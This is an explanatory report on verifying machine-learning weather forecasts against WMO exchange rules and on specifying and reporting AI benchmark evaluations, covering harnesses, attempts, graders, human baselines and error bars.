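In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched a machine-learning system in December 2025. According to Shi (2026), NOAA built the system on GraphCast and adjusted it with the agency's own analyses. NOAA checks the forecasts with its existing verification system.

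### Whether these scores enter the WMO exchange

It is unclear whether any centre sends scores for a machine-learning model to the lead centre. ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)* describes an exchange of scores for deterministic NWP forecasts from WMO centres and does not mention machine learning. Haiden and colleagues report the exchanged scores in one section and, in the next, scores for machine-learning forecasts that ECMWF ran itself.

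The file format can already accommodate machine-learning models, at least for surface weather, because each record carries the centre's own label for the model. Deciding what to submit is harder for a centre that runs both physics-based and machine-learning models. If it sends scores only for the better model, they will jump on the day it switches, and readers may mistake the change of model for a sudden improvement in the old one. Sending scores for both under separate labels would avoid this.

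WMO may settle how to score machine-learning models in its current revision of the verification standard. In October 2025, verification experts held a workshop in Montreal on how to compare machine-learning, physics-based and combined models fairly. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025) lists helping to inform the revision as one of the workshop's aims.

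### Training on the verification score

The exchange assumes that a centre builds a model first and scores it afterwards. Machine-learning developers use a score to build the model. They choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and the training program changes the model in whatever way reduces the loss. AICON's loss is a weighted mean squared error:

Loss = (1/N) Σ w(f − a)²

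Here f is the model's value, a is the reanalysis value, w is a weight and N scales the result. The weight includes the area around each grid point, as in the exchange's RMSE formula. It also includes factors for the variable and the height above the ground. Apart from these factors and the scaling, the loss is the square of the exchange's RMSE.

Training therefore applies the same pressure towards smooth forecasts as choosing model versions by RMSE, but automatically and at every step. The effect is strongest when the model trains on longer forecasts:

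1. The model predicts the state a few hours ahead.
2. It takes this prediction as input and predicts the next state, and so on, for example up to 24 hours.
3. The training program averages the losses over all the steps and adjusts the model to reduce the average.

A small shower may be predictable three hours ahead but not 24. Training on the longer sequence therefore teaches the model to blur such features, because blurring lowers the squared error when their position is uncertain.

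Göcke and colleagues tested this with a coarse version of AICON with a grid spacing of 52 kilometres. They trained it further on sequences of eight three-hour steps and scored its forecasts for June 2025. The model had a lower RMSE than the operational ICON for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but the extra training weakened features smaller than about 1,000 kilometres.

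DWD did not train the operational version this way because it wanted to keep the fine detail. Most other developers use longer sequences to improve their main scores. The mixed results for AICON may therefore partly reflect DWD's choice, and a ranking by RMSE alone would penalise DWD for it. The experiment does not show how much the choice raised RMSE, because the coarse and operational versions also differ in resolution and DWD tested them over different periods.

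A model's faults depend on the score used to train it. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, while training on others makes models predict too much rain. ECMWF has trained an ensemble model with a loss based on the CRPS, and *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the newer designs that have reduced the weaknesses of early models. An ensemble can represent uncertainty about a storm's position by placing the storm differently in each member, so blurring the storm does less to improve its score.

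Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, expect a growing risk of overfitting, where a model does well on everything its developers test and people then place unjustified trust in its untested results. They add that physics-based models also need scrutiny, because their developers adjust settings to improve scores too. Both kinds of model need tests of physical consistency and extreme weather as well as average errors.

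*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) proposes moving from verification towards falsification, which means looking for evidence that a forecast could not be a real state of the atmosphere. Negative rainfall, which some machine-learning models have produced, is an obvious example. A model can produce a few such values and still have an excellent average error.

### Where a forecast starts and what counts as the truth

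A machine-learning model that starts from ERA5 has an advantage no operational forecast can have, because its starting state uses observations that would not yet exist in real time. For a forecast starting at midnight, the ERA5 analysis uses observations made up to nine hours later, whereas ECMWF's operational analysis uses observations made up to three hours later.

Rasp and colleagues cite a test by GraphCast's developers of whether later observations in ERA5 affect forecast scores. For forecasts starting at 06:00 or 18:00 Universal Time, ERA5's initial conditions include observations from only the next three hours, a shorter period than for forecasts starting at midnight or noon. The developers compared the two groups and found that RMSE differed by up to 5%. WeatherBench 2 still uses midnight and noon because some important baseline forecasts exist only for those hours and most earlier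 evaluations used them.

A model trained on ERA5 learns some of ERA5's errors, so scoring it against ERA5 favours it. Rasp and colleagues score the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis instead, because the IFS would have an error against ERA5 even at the start of the forecast. They also include forecasts from a version of the IFS that starts from ERA5. These forecasts start from the same data as the machine-learning models and are scored against the same data, so they make a fairer comparison than the operational IFS does, although that version is several years old.

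Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started Pangu-Weather forecasts from both the operational analysis and ERA5. Although Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5, it generally scored better from the operational analysis for roughly the first four days. The researchers attribute this to the better quality of the operational analysis. However, they also scored the forecasts against that analysis, so the forecasts that started from it began with no measured error. The test can't separate this advantage from the effect of a better starting state.

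An operational analysis also changes whenever a centre upgrades its system, and the change may make a machine-learning model's forecasts worse. After ECMWF introduced a new version of the IFS, the AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced them to a change in soil moisture in the starting state. The AIFS had wrongly learned that wet soil produces rain directly. ECMWF corrected the soil moisture and retrained the model to rely less on it, which also improved its scores slightly.

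Haiden and colleagues found that a machine-learning model's lead over physics-based models tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain the model on more recent analyses. ECMWF's advisory committee noted a small drop in the skill of the AIFS and several similar models over the year to October 2025. WMO requires a yearly declaration of changes for physics-based models. A similar declaration for machine-learning models should therefore also give the date of the last retraining and the data used.

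### Test years that overlap with training

A model can reproduce weather from its training data, so tests on past years need a rule requiring developers to use dates outside that data. The WMO exchange never needed such a rule, because centres make their forecasts before the weather happens.

Rasp and colleagues say that Pangu-Weather was trained on data from 1979 to 2017, but a caption in the paper by Ben Bouallègue and colleagues extends this to 2018. The discrepancy matters because ECMWF tested the model's cyclone forecasts on storms from 2018. If the caption were right, the training data would have included the year used for the test.

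A separate test year gradually becomes a less reliable test as developers reuse it to compare models. If they try 50 designs and publish the one that scores best on 2020, they have fitted their choice to that year, even if no model trained on it. A new year of weather solves the problem until developers use it for training or for choosing between models.

### Models from companies

WMO's rules apply to its members and their forecasting centres. Google DeepMind and Huawei have no duty to submit scores, explain a change in their models or keep publishing results that have become worse. They can also choose which comparisons to include in their papers.

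ECMWF fills part of this gap by running several outside models every day and publishing their RMSE, anomaly correlation and forecast activity next to those of the AIFS. The scores cover two upper-air variables, and temperature and wind near the ground. Scoring physics-based models independently in this way would take a great deal of computing power, but machine-learning forecasts need little enough to make it routine.

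ECMWF can run and score a company's model only if the company releases it. ECMWF does not maintain these outside models, so a declining curve may mean that the released version has aged, while the company has a better one it hasn't released. Running a model again may also not reproduce a forecast exactly. DWD gave up bit-for-bit reproducibility for AICON because it would have required too much computing. Anyone who wants to check a published score therefore needs the stored forecast as well as the model.

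### A shared archive of forecasts

In late 2024 the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation started the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), with WMO's support. Its participants contribute whole forecasts, which verification experts then score. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe the design:

- Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every third day of 2024. Many machine-learning models had trained on data up to 2022, sometimes with later adjustments, so a recent year reduces the risk of overlap.
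- Participants convert their forecasts to a 0.25° grid, which has about 36 times as many points as the grid of the WMO exchange.
- In one stream, forecasts start from each centre's own analysis. In the other, they all start from ECMWF's operational analysis.
- Analyses from five centres serve as references, to reduce the advantage of scoring a model against its own analysis.
- Participants can add new forecasts to the archive but cannot change existing ones.

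With two streams, readers can separate the quality of a model from the quality of the analysis it starts from. If a centre's forecasts are worse than ECMWF's in the first stream but equal in the second, the centre should work on its analysis. Readers cannot tell this from the monthly exchange, because every centre starts from its own analysis.

By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed 42 sets of forecasts. The institutions are in Europe, North and South America and Asia, and include the Chinese and Brazilian centres whose rows were empty in WMO's 2012 table. Ten institutions entered physics-based models and six entered machine-learning models. ECMWF, the Met Office and the Canadian centre also entered hybrids, in which a physics-based model follows a machine-learning forecast for features larger than 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres and calculates the smaller ones.

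The first results cover global temperature at 500 hPa. Among physics-based models that started from their own analyses, ECMWF's was the most accurate. All the others improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the RMSE of the German weather service (DWD) model became indistinguishable from that of ECMWF's model. For this variable, ECMWF's lead over DWD appears to come from its analysis rather than its forecast model.

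For machine-learning models, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also measured how much of the real wind variation each forecast kept for features of different sizes. They took the ratio of forecast to analysed energy at each wavelength, averaged it over all forecasts and took the square root. A result of 1 means features of that size are as strong as in the analysis, and 0.5 means they are half as strong. This is similar to forecast activity but is calculated separately for each size, so weak small features are visible even when large ones are strong.

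| Machine-learning model | RMSE of temperature | Strength of wind features at day ten |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Japan and NOAA, based on GraphCast's design | Close to ECMWF's physics-based model | Too weak below about 2,000 km |
| ECMWF | Lower than its physics-based model | Too weak below about 2,000 km |
| Germany, trained only on three-hour steps | Grows faster than in the other models | Also too weak, but the strongest of the six |
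| China, trained on forecasts up to ten days | Lowest of all after day seven | Too weak below about 8,000 km |

The Chinese model scores better on RMSE in the last days of the forecast because it smooths out much of the weather. Its forecasts resemble an ensemble average, which WMO does not allow centres to submit as their deterministic forecast. The rule is based on how a centre made the forecast, so it would allow a single run of a model that has learned to produce forecasts resembling an average.

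The hybrids show the same trade-off in reverse. Their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 degrees higher than that of the machine-learning forecasts they followed, apparently because they restored small features and sometimes misplaced them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues welcome the extra detail despite the worse score.

WMO could detect such smoothing on the common 1.5° grid. The grid can represent waves as short as about 330 kilometres, and the loss of strength begins at wavelengths of 2,000 kilometres. Adding the strength ratio at a few wavelengths to the exchange would probably reveal more about machine-learning models than the current activity measures do.

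The Canadian and NOAA machine-learning models had lower errors on days three to seven when they started from ECMWF's analysis, but the reason is unclear. The quality of that analysis may have helped, or the models may have done better because the input resembled the ERA5 and ECMWF analyses they were trained on. The German model was trained on a different reanalysis, so running it from ECMWF's analysis could help to decide between the two explanations. DWD had not yet contributed that run.

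The project tests models on only one year, 2024, which contains few extreme events, and its archive holds no ensemble forecasts. The organisers would welcome forecasts from companies but have none so far. Developers will soon train their models on data from 2024, so that year will no longer provide an independent test. The organisers acknowledge that they may have to give up testing on past forecasts, but they have not settled on a replacement.

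### Forecasts submitted before the outcome

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition that WMO has endorsed as a pilot project, avoids the overlap because teams forecast periods that still lie in the future. They have submitted forecasts every week since August 2025. According to Loegel, the competition's lead organiser, the forecasts are global, on a 1.5° grid, and cover temperature near the ground, sea-level pressure and rain for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32.

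At this range nobody can predict the weather on a given day, so teams forecast probabilities for the weekly average or total. Five categories are defined from each place's past climate, from the coldest fifth of weeks to the warmest, so that each is equally likely in the long run. A team might give these categories probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The chance that the week falls below each of the four boundaries is then 10, 25, 45 and 70%.

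The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors of these four numbers, much as the CRPS does for a continuous range. If the week turns out to be in the warmest fifth, it was not below any of the boundaries, so the score is 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.70², or 0.765. A forecast of 20% for every category would score 1.20, so the skill score is 1 − 0.765/1.20, or 0.36. If the week is in the coldest fifth, the first forecast has a skill score of −0.47.

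The team's good and bad weeks nearly cancel out, so its long-run skill is only 0.08 even if its probabilities are exactly right. Small differences on the leaderboard can therefore matter. But luck can strongly affect the ranking in any one competition period, because each period has just 13 weekly forecasts and neighbouring weeks are often alike.

The score is proper, like the Brier score and the CRPS. Training a model directly on it does less harm than training on RMSE, because a cautious probability is a legitimate forecast when the outcome is uncertain. However, scoring probabilities separately for each place does not test whether a model can produce a realistic weather map.

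By March 2026, 42 teams from 15 countries had entered, according to ECMWF (2026). Most submissions came from Europe, China and the United States, but teams from Kenya, Niger, Morocco, South Africa and Peru also took part. The entrants include companies, which take part voluntarily.

In the first period, September to November 2025, an entry from a Microsoft-led team came first in all six categories (every variable in both forecast weeks). *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the entry beat 34 teams, three versions of the AIFS and the bias-corrected physics-based forecasts of six centres. A Microsoft-led team won again from December to February, so luck is unlikely to explain the results.

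The winning method uses machine learning to correct errors in existing forecasts, including ECMWF's physics-based ones. The Jiangsu Climate Center in China, which finished second in the winter period for forecasts of the third week ahead, says its method for forecasting rain needed fewer than 100 lines of additional code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

Models that work without physics-based forecasts have done less well. In March 2026 ECMWF described the AIFS as the best purely data-driven entry. By October, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) ranked FuXi-S2S, a Chinese model, first among "largely data-driven systems". The two descriptions may not cover the same entries, so FuXi-S2S may not have overtaken the AIFS.

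Many teams struggled at first to beat the constant forecast of 20% per category, but ECMWF reports that more of them did so in later periods. A WMO challenge in 2021 had brought only modest progress at this range, so the improvement is encouraging, though more predictable weather could explain part of it.

ECMWF runs the competition and takes part in it, as it does in the WMO exchange. It publishes every submitted forecast after each 13-week period, so outsiders can recompute the rankings or apply a different score, which they cannot do with the regional averages in the monthly exchange. In August 2026 an advisory board that included a WMO representative discussed an extended competition with new variables. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) lists Nishadh Kalladath, who competes with the Kenyan team, as a board member, so at least one participant besides ECMWF has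 a say in the next rules.

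## Specifying and reporting AI model evaluations so that scores can be compared

General AI models, which answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer, also get scores on standard tests called benchmarks. A benchmark fixes the questions, but whoever runs it can often choose other details, such as how the model receives each question, how many tries it gets and who marks the answers. Two organisations can therefore publish very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either making a mistake.

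Most of the weather rules that concern the score have a counterpart in AI testing:

| Weather exchange | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Fixed variables, regions and lead times | Test version and set of tasks |
| Common grid and conversion method | Evaluation harness: the software, prompts, tools and settings with which the model runs |
| A single run counts as the deterministic forecast | Number of attempts, and which of them count |
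| No rule on computing power | Limit on thinking time, text or money |
| Analyses and screened observations | Answer key and grader |
| Common climatology | Reference baseline, such as human results |
| Averaging rule for each score | Averaging rule over tasks and categories |
| Block bootstrap | Error bars |
| Yearly declaration of changes | Declaration of changes to the model, harness or grader |

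WMO did not need a rule on computing power, probably because a forecasting centre can use only what its own machine provides before the forecast is due. But anyone who tests an AI model can pay for it to use more computing power during the test.

### One model with two scores

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means it completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

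In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Comparing 100% with 79% puts OpenAI's model 21 points ahead, but it is almost nine points behind when both models are scored on the standard setup.

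The two setups differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives full results for an earlier version of the same model, tested at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

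| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

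With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored with maximum effort on the standard harness. Effort changed the score by 45 points on the standard harness but by only about three with the adapter. The claim that "more reasoning helps a lot on this benchmark" is therefore true only for the standard harness.

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best result from each column, but those results come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The table has no error bars, so readers cannot tell whether the difference between 99.9% and 98.6% is more than noise, or whether the odd dip at low effort on the standard harness would recur in a second run.

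### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI had looked into the cause two months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before its next move, though it could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes. But once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

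OpenAI wrote its own version of the harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together and published no separate scores, so the test does not show which change had the larger effect.

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. This gives three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games:

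| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version, with reasoning kept and old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure also involves a different rule on attempts. Schema first ran each game at the second-highest effort level. If the score was below 80, it ran the game again at maximum effort and kept the higher score. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game, for an average of 75. Under this rule, it keeps a 90 half of the time and otherwise runs the game again, scoring 75 on average, so its expected score is 82.5. The rule therefore adds 7.5 points even if maximum effort does not improve the model's performance. Zeng and colleagues disclose the rule, but their score and a score from a single run measure different things.

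The Next Web's article on GPT-6 Astra's launch, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. The criticism of the comparison is fair, but the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar memory settings, so the newer model accounts for much of the difference.

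### Choosing between a common and an adapted harness

OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings it uses in its products, because it trains its models to work with those settings and customers will use the same ones. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it could still be right. The Japan Meteorological Agency has a similar rule for ensembles, which a centre must score in the form it recommends to its users.

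The argument for a common harness is that without one, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better software around it. ARC Prize gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve its games through that interface.

However, a common harness may favour some models over others. One that discards private reasoning probably does more harm to a model trained to rely on it than to a model that writes everything in its notes. Similarly, the weather comparison WP-MIP starts every model from ECMWF's analysis, which may favour those trained on ECMWF data.

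Much like WP-MIP with its two streams, ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard and the adapted harness, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted score is closer to what a customer gets. The adapted score is also more useful for judging whether a model could do something dangerous, because a weak harness can hide a model's abilities.

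Even two scores may not show everything a model can do. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

### Test versions and attempts

A benchmark can have several sets of tasks, so its name alone does not identify the test. On the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize does not publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition, explains that the organisation reports record scores only on its semi-private and private tasks, partly to reduce the risk that models have already seen the tasks. Schema's 95.35% is for the public games, so it should be compared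 with the 13.3%.

AI benchmarks also change much faster than the weather exchange, which has kept the same grid for over a decade. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, lists version 4.0 of the programming test Terminal-Bench as current and version 2.1 as retired. If a score is reported without a version number, readers may be unable to tell which version produced it. When a test changes, the organiser can run a few models on both versions, as WMO planned to do with its old and new rules.

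Version numbers do not help if outsiders cannot get the test. Most of the benchmarks Mowshowitz lists from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 have exact version numbers, but one is an internal test. He also finds that the company selected the graphs somewhat to favour its own models, and some graphs show no other company's models. WMO's mandatory set of scores limits this kind of selection.

Evaluators need to record the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the reason for every rerun. They can reasonably restart a task because a server failed, but if they restart it because the answer was wrong, they should count the rerun as a second attempt when scoring.

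### Compute

A model can often score higher by thinking for longer, so a comparison should fix the amount of computing or report it. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's overall index at its maximum setting, but at the next setting down it ties with its rivals at 62 points. A table with one row per model would show a lead or a tie, depending on the setting used.

Cost is a practical measure, though prices change and developers set them. If ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set contains 55 games, as ARC Prize said earlier in the year, GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. It also calculated the price of the electricity a human brain uses, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. The two human costs differ by a factor of about 19,000, so evaluators have to record what a cost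 includes.

Spending limits can also stop a test early. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a thread on a record score of 1.5%, ARC Prize wrote that the run had exceeded its $10,000 testing limit and that ARC Prize would introduce a fixed maximum per game. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs in the table above cost well over $10,000, so the old limit evidently no longer applied. This matters when comparing the two models, because a run that reaches its spending limit mid-game gets a lower score.

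The same benchmark can have several leaderboards with different limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry for ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's 2026 competition scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored a similar 70.3% on the standard harness, but competition entries are purpose-built systems that run offline under strict computing limits, so the scores do not show that the two systems are equally capable.

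### Graders and answer keys

A program can check the answers to many questions, but it first has to find each answer in the model's text. This step can introduce errors, just as converting a forecast to the common grid can. If the program looks for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, a model that writes "the correct option is C" gets no credit, even if C is right. Artificial Analysis publishes its rules for extracting answers, along with its prompts and test settings, so others can look for such faults.

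Open-ended tasks need a person or another AI model as the grader. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social behaviour in everyday situations, checks its AI grader in two ways. In the first check, the grader marked 273 recorded episodes again and reached the same result every time. A consistent grader can still be wrong, so the second check compared it with three people on a sample of individual marking criteria. The grader agreed with the majority of the three people about 90% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

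*LUDIUS* also reports the agreement as a kappa of about 0.8. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If half of all items pass, two graders who toss coins will agree on 50% of them. Agreement of 90% is then 40 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.8.

Even random grading errors affect comparisons between models. Suppose a grader gets 10% of its decisions wrong, equally often for good and bad answers. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 60% of the time will score 58%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16.

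The errors are more harmful if they favour one model, as happens when a weather centre scores a forecast against its own analysis. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test built with the help of a reference language model, avoids a similar problem by not scoring that model, because it helped select the items and the resulting measure of difficulty fits it better than it fits any other. The same caution seems sensible when a company's model grades answers from the company's other models.

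Some tests also use an AI model to play a person. In *LUDIUS*, 84% of the simulated person's reactions came from a prepared list. The software made up a new reaction in 10% of cases and stayed silent in the rest. The made-up reactions changed the final result in only 6 of 1,500 episodes. Other tests may rely much more on made-up reactions, so the record should name the model that produces them.

### The human baseline

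"Humans score 100%" can mean several things. For ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark before ARC-AGI-3, it means that each task was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried it, even if no one person solved them all. On the original ARC-AGI-1 tasks, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task.

ARC-AGI-3's baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, excluding those who gave up. Half of the people who finished took at least that many actions, so a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% would look far below human performance when compared with the 100% baseline, but well above it when compared with the average tester.

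*PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, reports its human baseline more clearly. Five people each answered the same 300 questions once, and the paper gives all five scores, which range from 84.33% to 86.67%. Readers can see that the average score was about 85% and that the five scores hardly differed.

### Averages and error bars

The averaging rule also changes the score for the same answers. The five people got 1,279 of 1,500 answers right, or 85.27%. The benchmark's eight categories contain different numbers of questions, so giving each category equal weight changes the average to 84.82%.

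Half a point is small, but the choice of weighting can reverse a ranking when models have uneven skills. Suppose a test has 80 reading questions and 20 arithmetic questions. Model A gets 90% of the reading and 50% of the arithmetic right, and model B gets 80% of both. A wins by 82% to 80% if all questions count equally, but B wins by 80% to 70% if the two categories count equally. Either rule is defensible, provided the organiser chooses it before seeing the results.

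Error bars on AI scores have to account for which questions happened to be in the test, rather than which days happened to fall in the month, as with weather scores. *Artificiality's First Exam* therefore computes intervals for some of its results by resampling its items with replacement 4,000 times. If several questions are variants of one another, it is safer to resample each group as a whole, for the same reason that the block bootstrap draws neighbouring days together.

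When two models are run on the same test, the confidence interval should be calculated from the difference between their scores on each task. If Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval around the average lead over 55 games would be about 8 points either way. The actual lead was 8.7 points, so it would only just be distinguishable from luck. The true standard deviation could be larger or smaller, and calculating it would require game-by-game scores for both models.

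### Declaring changes

A weather centre must declare every change to its model or scoring once a year, but annual declarations would be too slow for AI. In the same thread on Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize linked to a revision of the standard harness's default prompt. In the new wording, the model is invited to carry useful context forward with each action and told that the harness will carry out the last action mentioned. Under the old prompt, a model that ended its answer by discussing a move it had rejected could have made that move by accident.

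This revision looks like an improvement, and anyone could see it in the code ARC Prize published. But the harness kept the name "standard", and scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable. A version number next to every score would make the change visible. The organiser could also run one older model with both prompts to measure how much the new wording affects its score.

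### What a single score hides

Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a question right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are right every time. This Google benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

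The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). The gap between the highest and lowest scores therefore grew from about 2 percentage points to about 12.

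The usual score, the percentage of correct answers, doesn't measure how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose two models each get 97% of answers right on a test of 100 questions with four tries per question. One always fails the same three questions, while the other makes one mistake on each of 12 questions. The first gets 97 questions right on all four tries, and the second gets 88. The first model is easier to work with for someone who wants to automate a task, because its failures are predictable.

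Giving models credit for a family when they succeed in just one of four tries hides the problem. The same five models all scored 100% under this rule. Across all 18 models, this generous score exceeded the strict one by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

An overall score also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A buyer who needs a model to read documents should therefore draw a different conclusion from the same 97% score than one who needs it to inspect photographs.

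Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions, so the figures do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The selection may also put those five models at a disadvantage. Kelly and colleagues limited the test to questions with a single exchange so that tools and harnesses would not affect the results.

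### Formats and reporting standards

Several projects already set out what a report on an AI evaluation should contain, some by defining a file format for the results. Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, logs each run's task, model, settings, software versions and amount of text used, along with the input, output and grade for every question. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval research coalition, defines a common format for results from different testing programs, including Inspect. The format can hold both overall scores and results for individual questions, and the project checks files before adding them to a shared collection.

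Other standards cover written reports. STREAM, published in August 2025, is for developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks them to explain:

- why the test is relevant to the threat
- how they built and graded it
- how they got the model to perform at its best
- how the model and any comparison group performed
- how they interpreted the results.

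The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for similar details. Signatories that develop the most advanced models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and how the results compare with human baselines, other versions of the model and other test settings. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

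Five samples help a regulator understand what a test involves but are far too few to check a score. If a model succeeds 85% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all five samples will be successes. The full report also goes to the regulator rather than the public, so it does little to help outsiders compare models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance in January 2026 on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

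Under these formats and standards, people mostly disclose their choices, whereas WMO makes many of the choices for them. For example, every centre has to use the 1.5° grid. If one report gave 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and another gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, the scores might not be fairly comparable even if both reports described their harnesses fully. The descriptions would at least warn readers of this. To get comparable scores, somebody also has to standardize the choices, as ARC Prize does with its standard harness and Artificial Analysis does with its published protocol.

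### A sample record

The record below contains what a second organisation would need to reproduce a score. The model, the test and all the values are invented.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 417, version 2, 10 November 2026; version 1 remains available |
| Tester and dates | Example Lab, 3–4 November 2026 |
| Model | Sample-1, version of 12 October 2026, through the developer's public interface |
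| Test | OfficeTasks 2.1, unpublished set, 200 tasks in 50 families of four; checksum of the task file attached |
| Harness | OfficeRunner 1.4; code, prompts and tool descriptions attached |
| Tools and memory | Python without internet access; keeps reasoning between steps and summarises after 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text) |
| Settings | Reasoning effort "high", temperature (randomness of the output) 1 |
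| Limit per attempt | 30,000 output tokens; nine attempts reached it and count as failures |
| Attempts | Four per task, all counted, 800 in total |
| Reruns | Three, all after server failures; logs attached |
| Grader | A program for 160 tasks; the AI model Judge-2 for the other 40, with its version and prompt attached |
| Check of the AI grader | Agreed with human markers on 94 of 100 sampled answers |
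| Tasks by number of correct attempts | None: 12; one: 6; two: 14; three: 26; four: 142 |
| Main score | Correct attempts, all tasks weighted equally: 680 of 800, or 85.0% |
| 95% interval | 80.7% to 89.0%, from 4,000 random draws of whole families |
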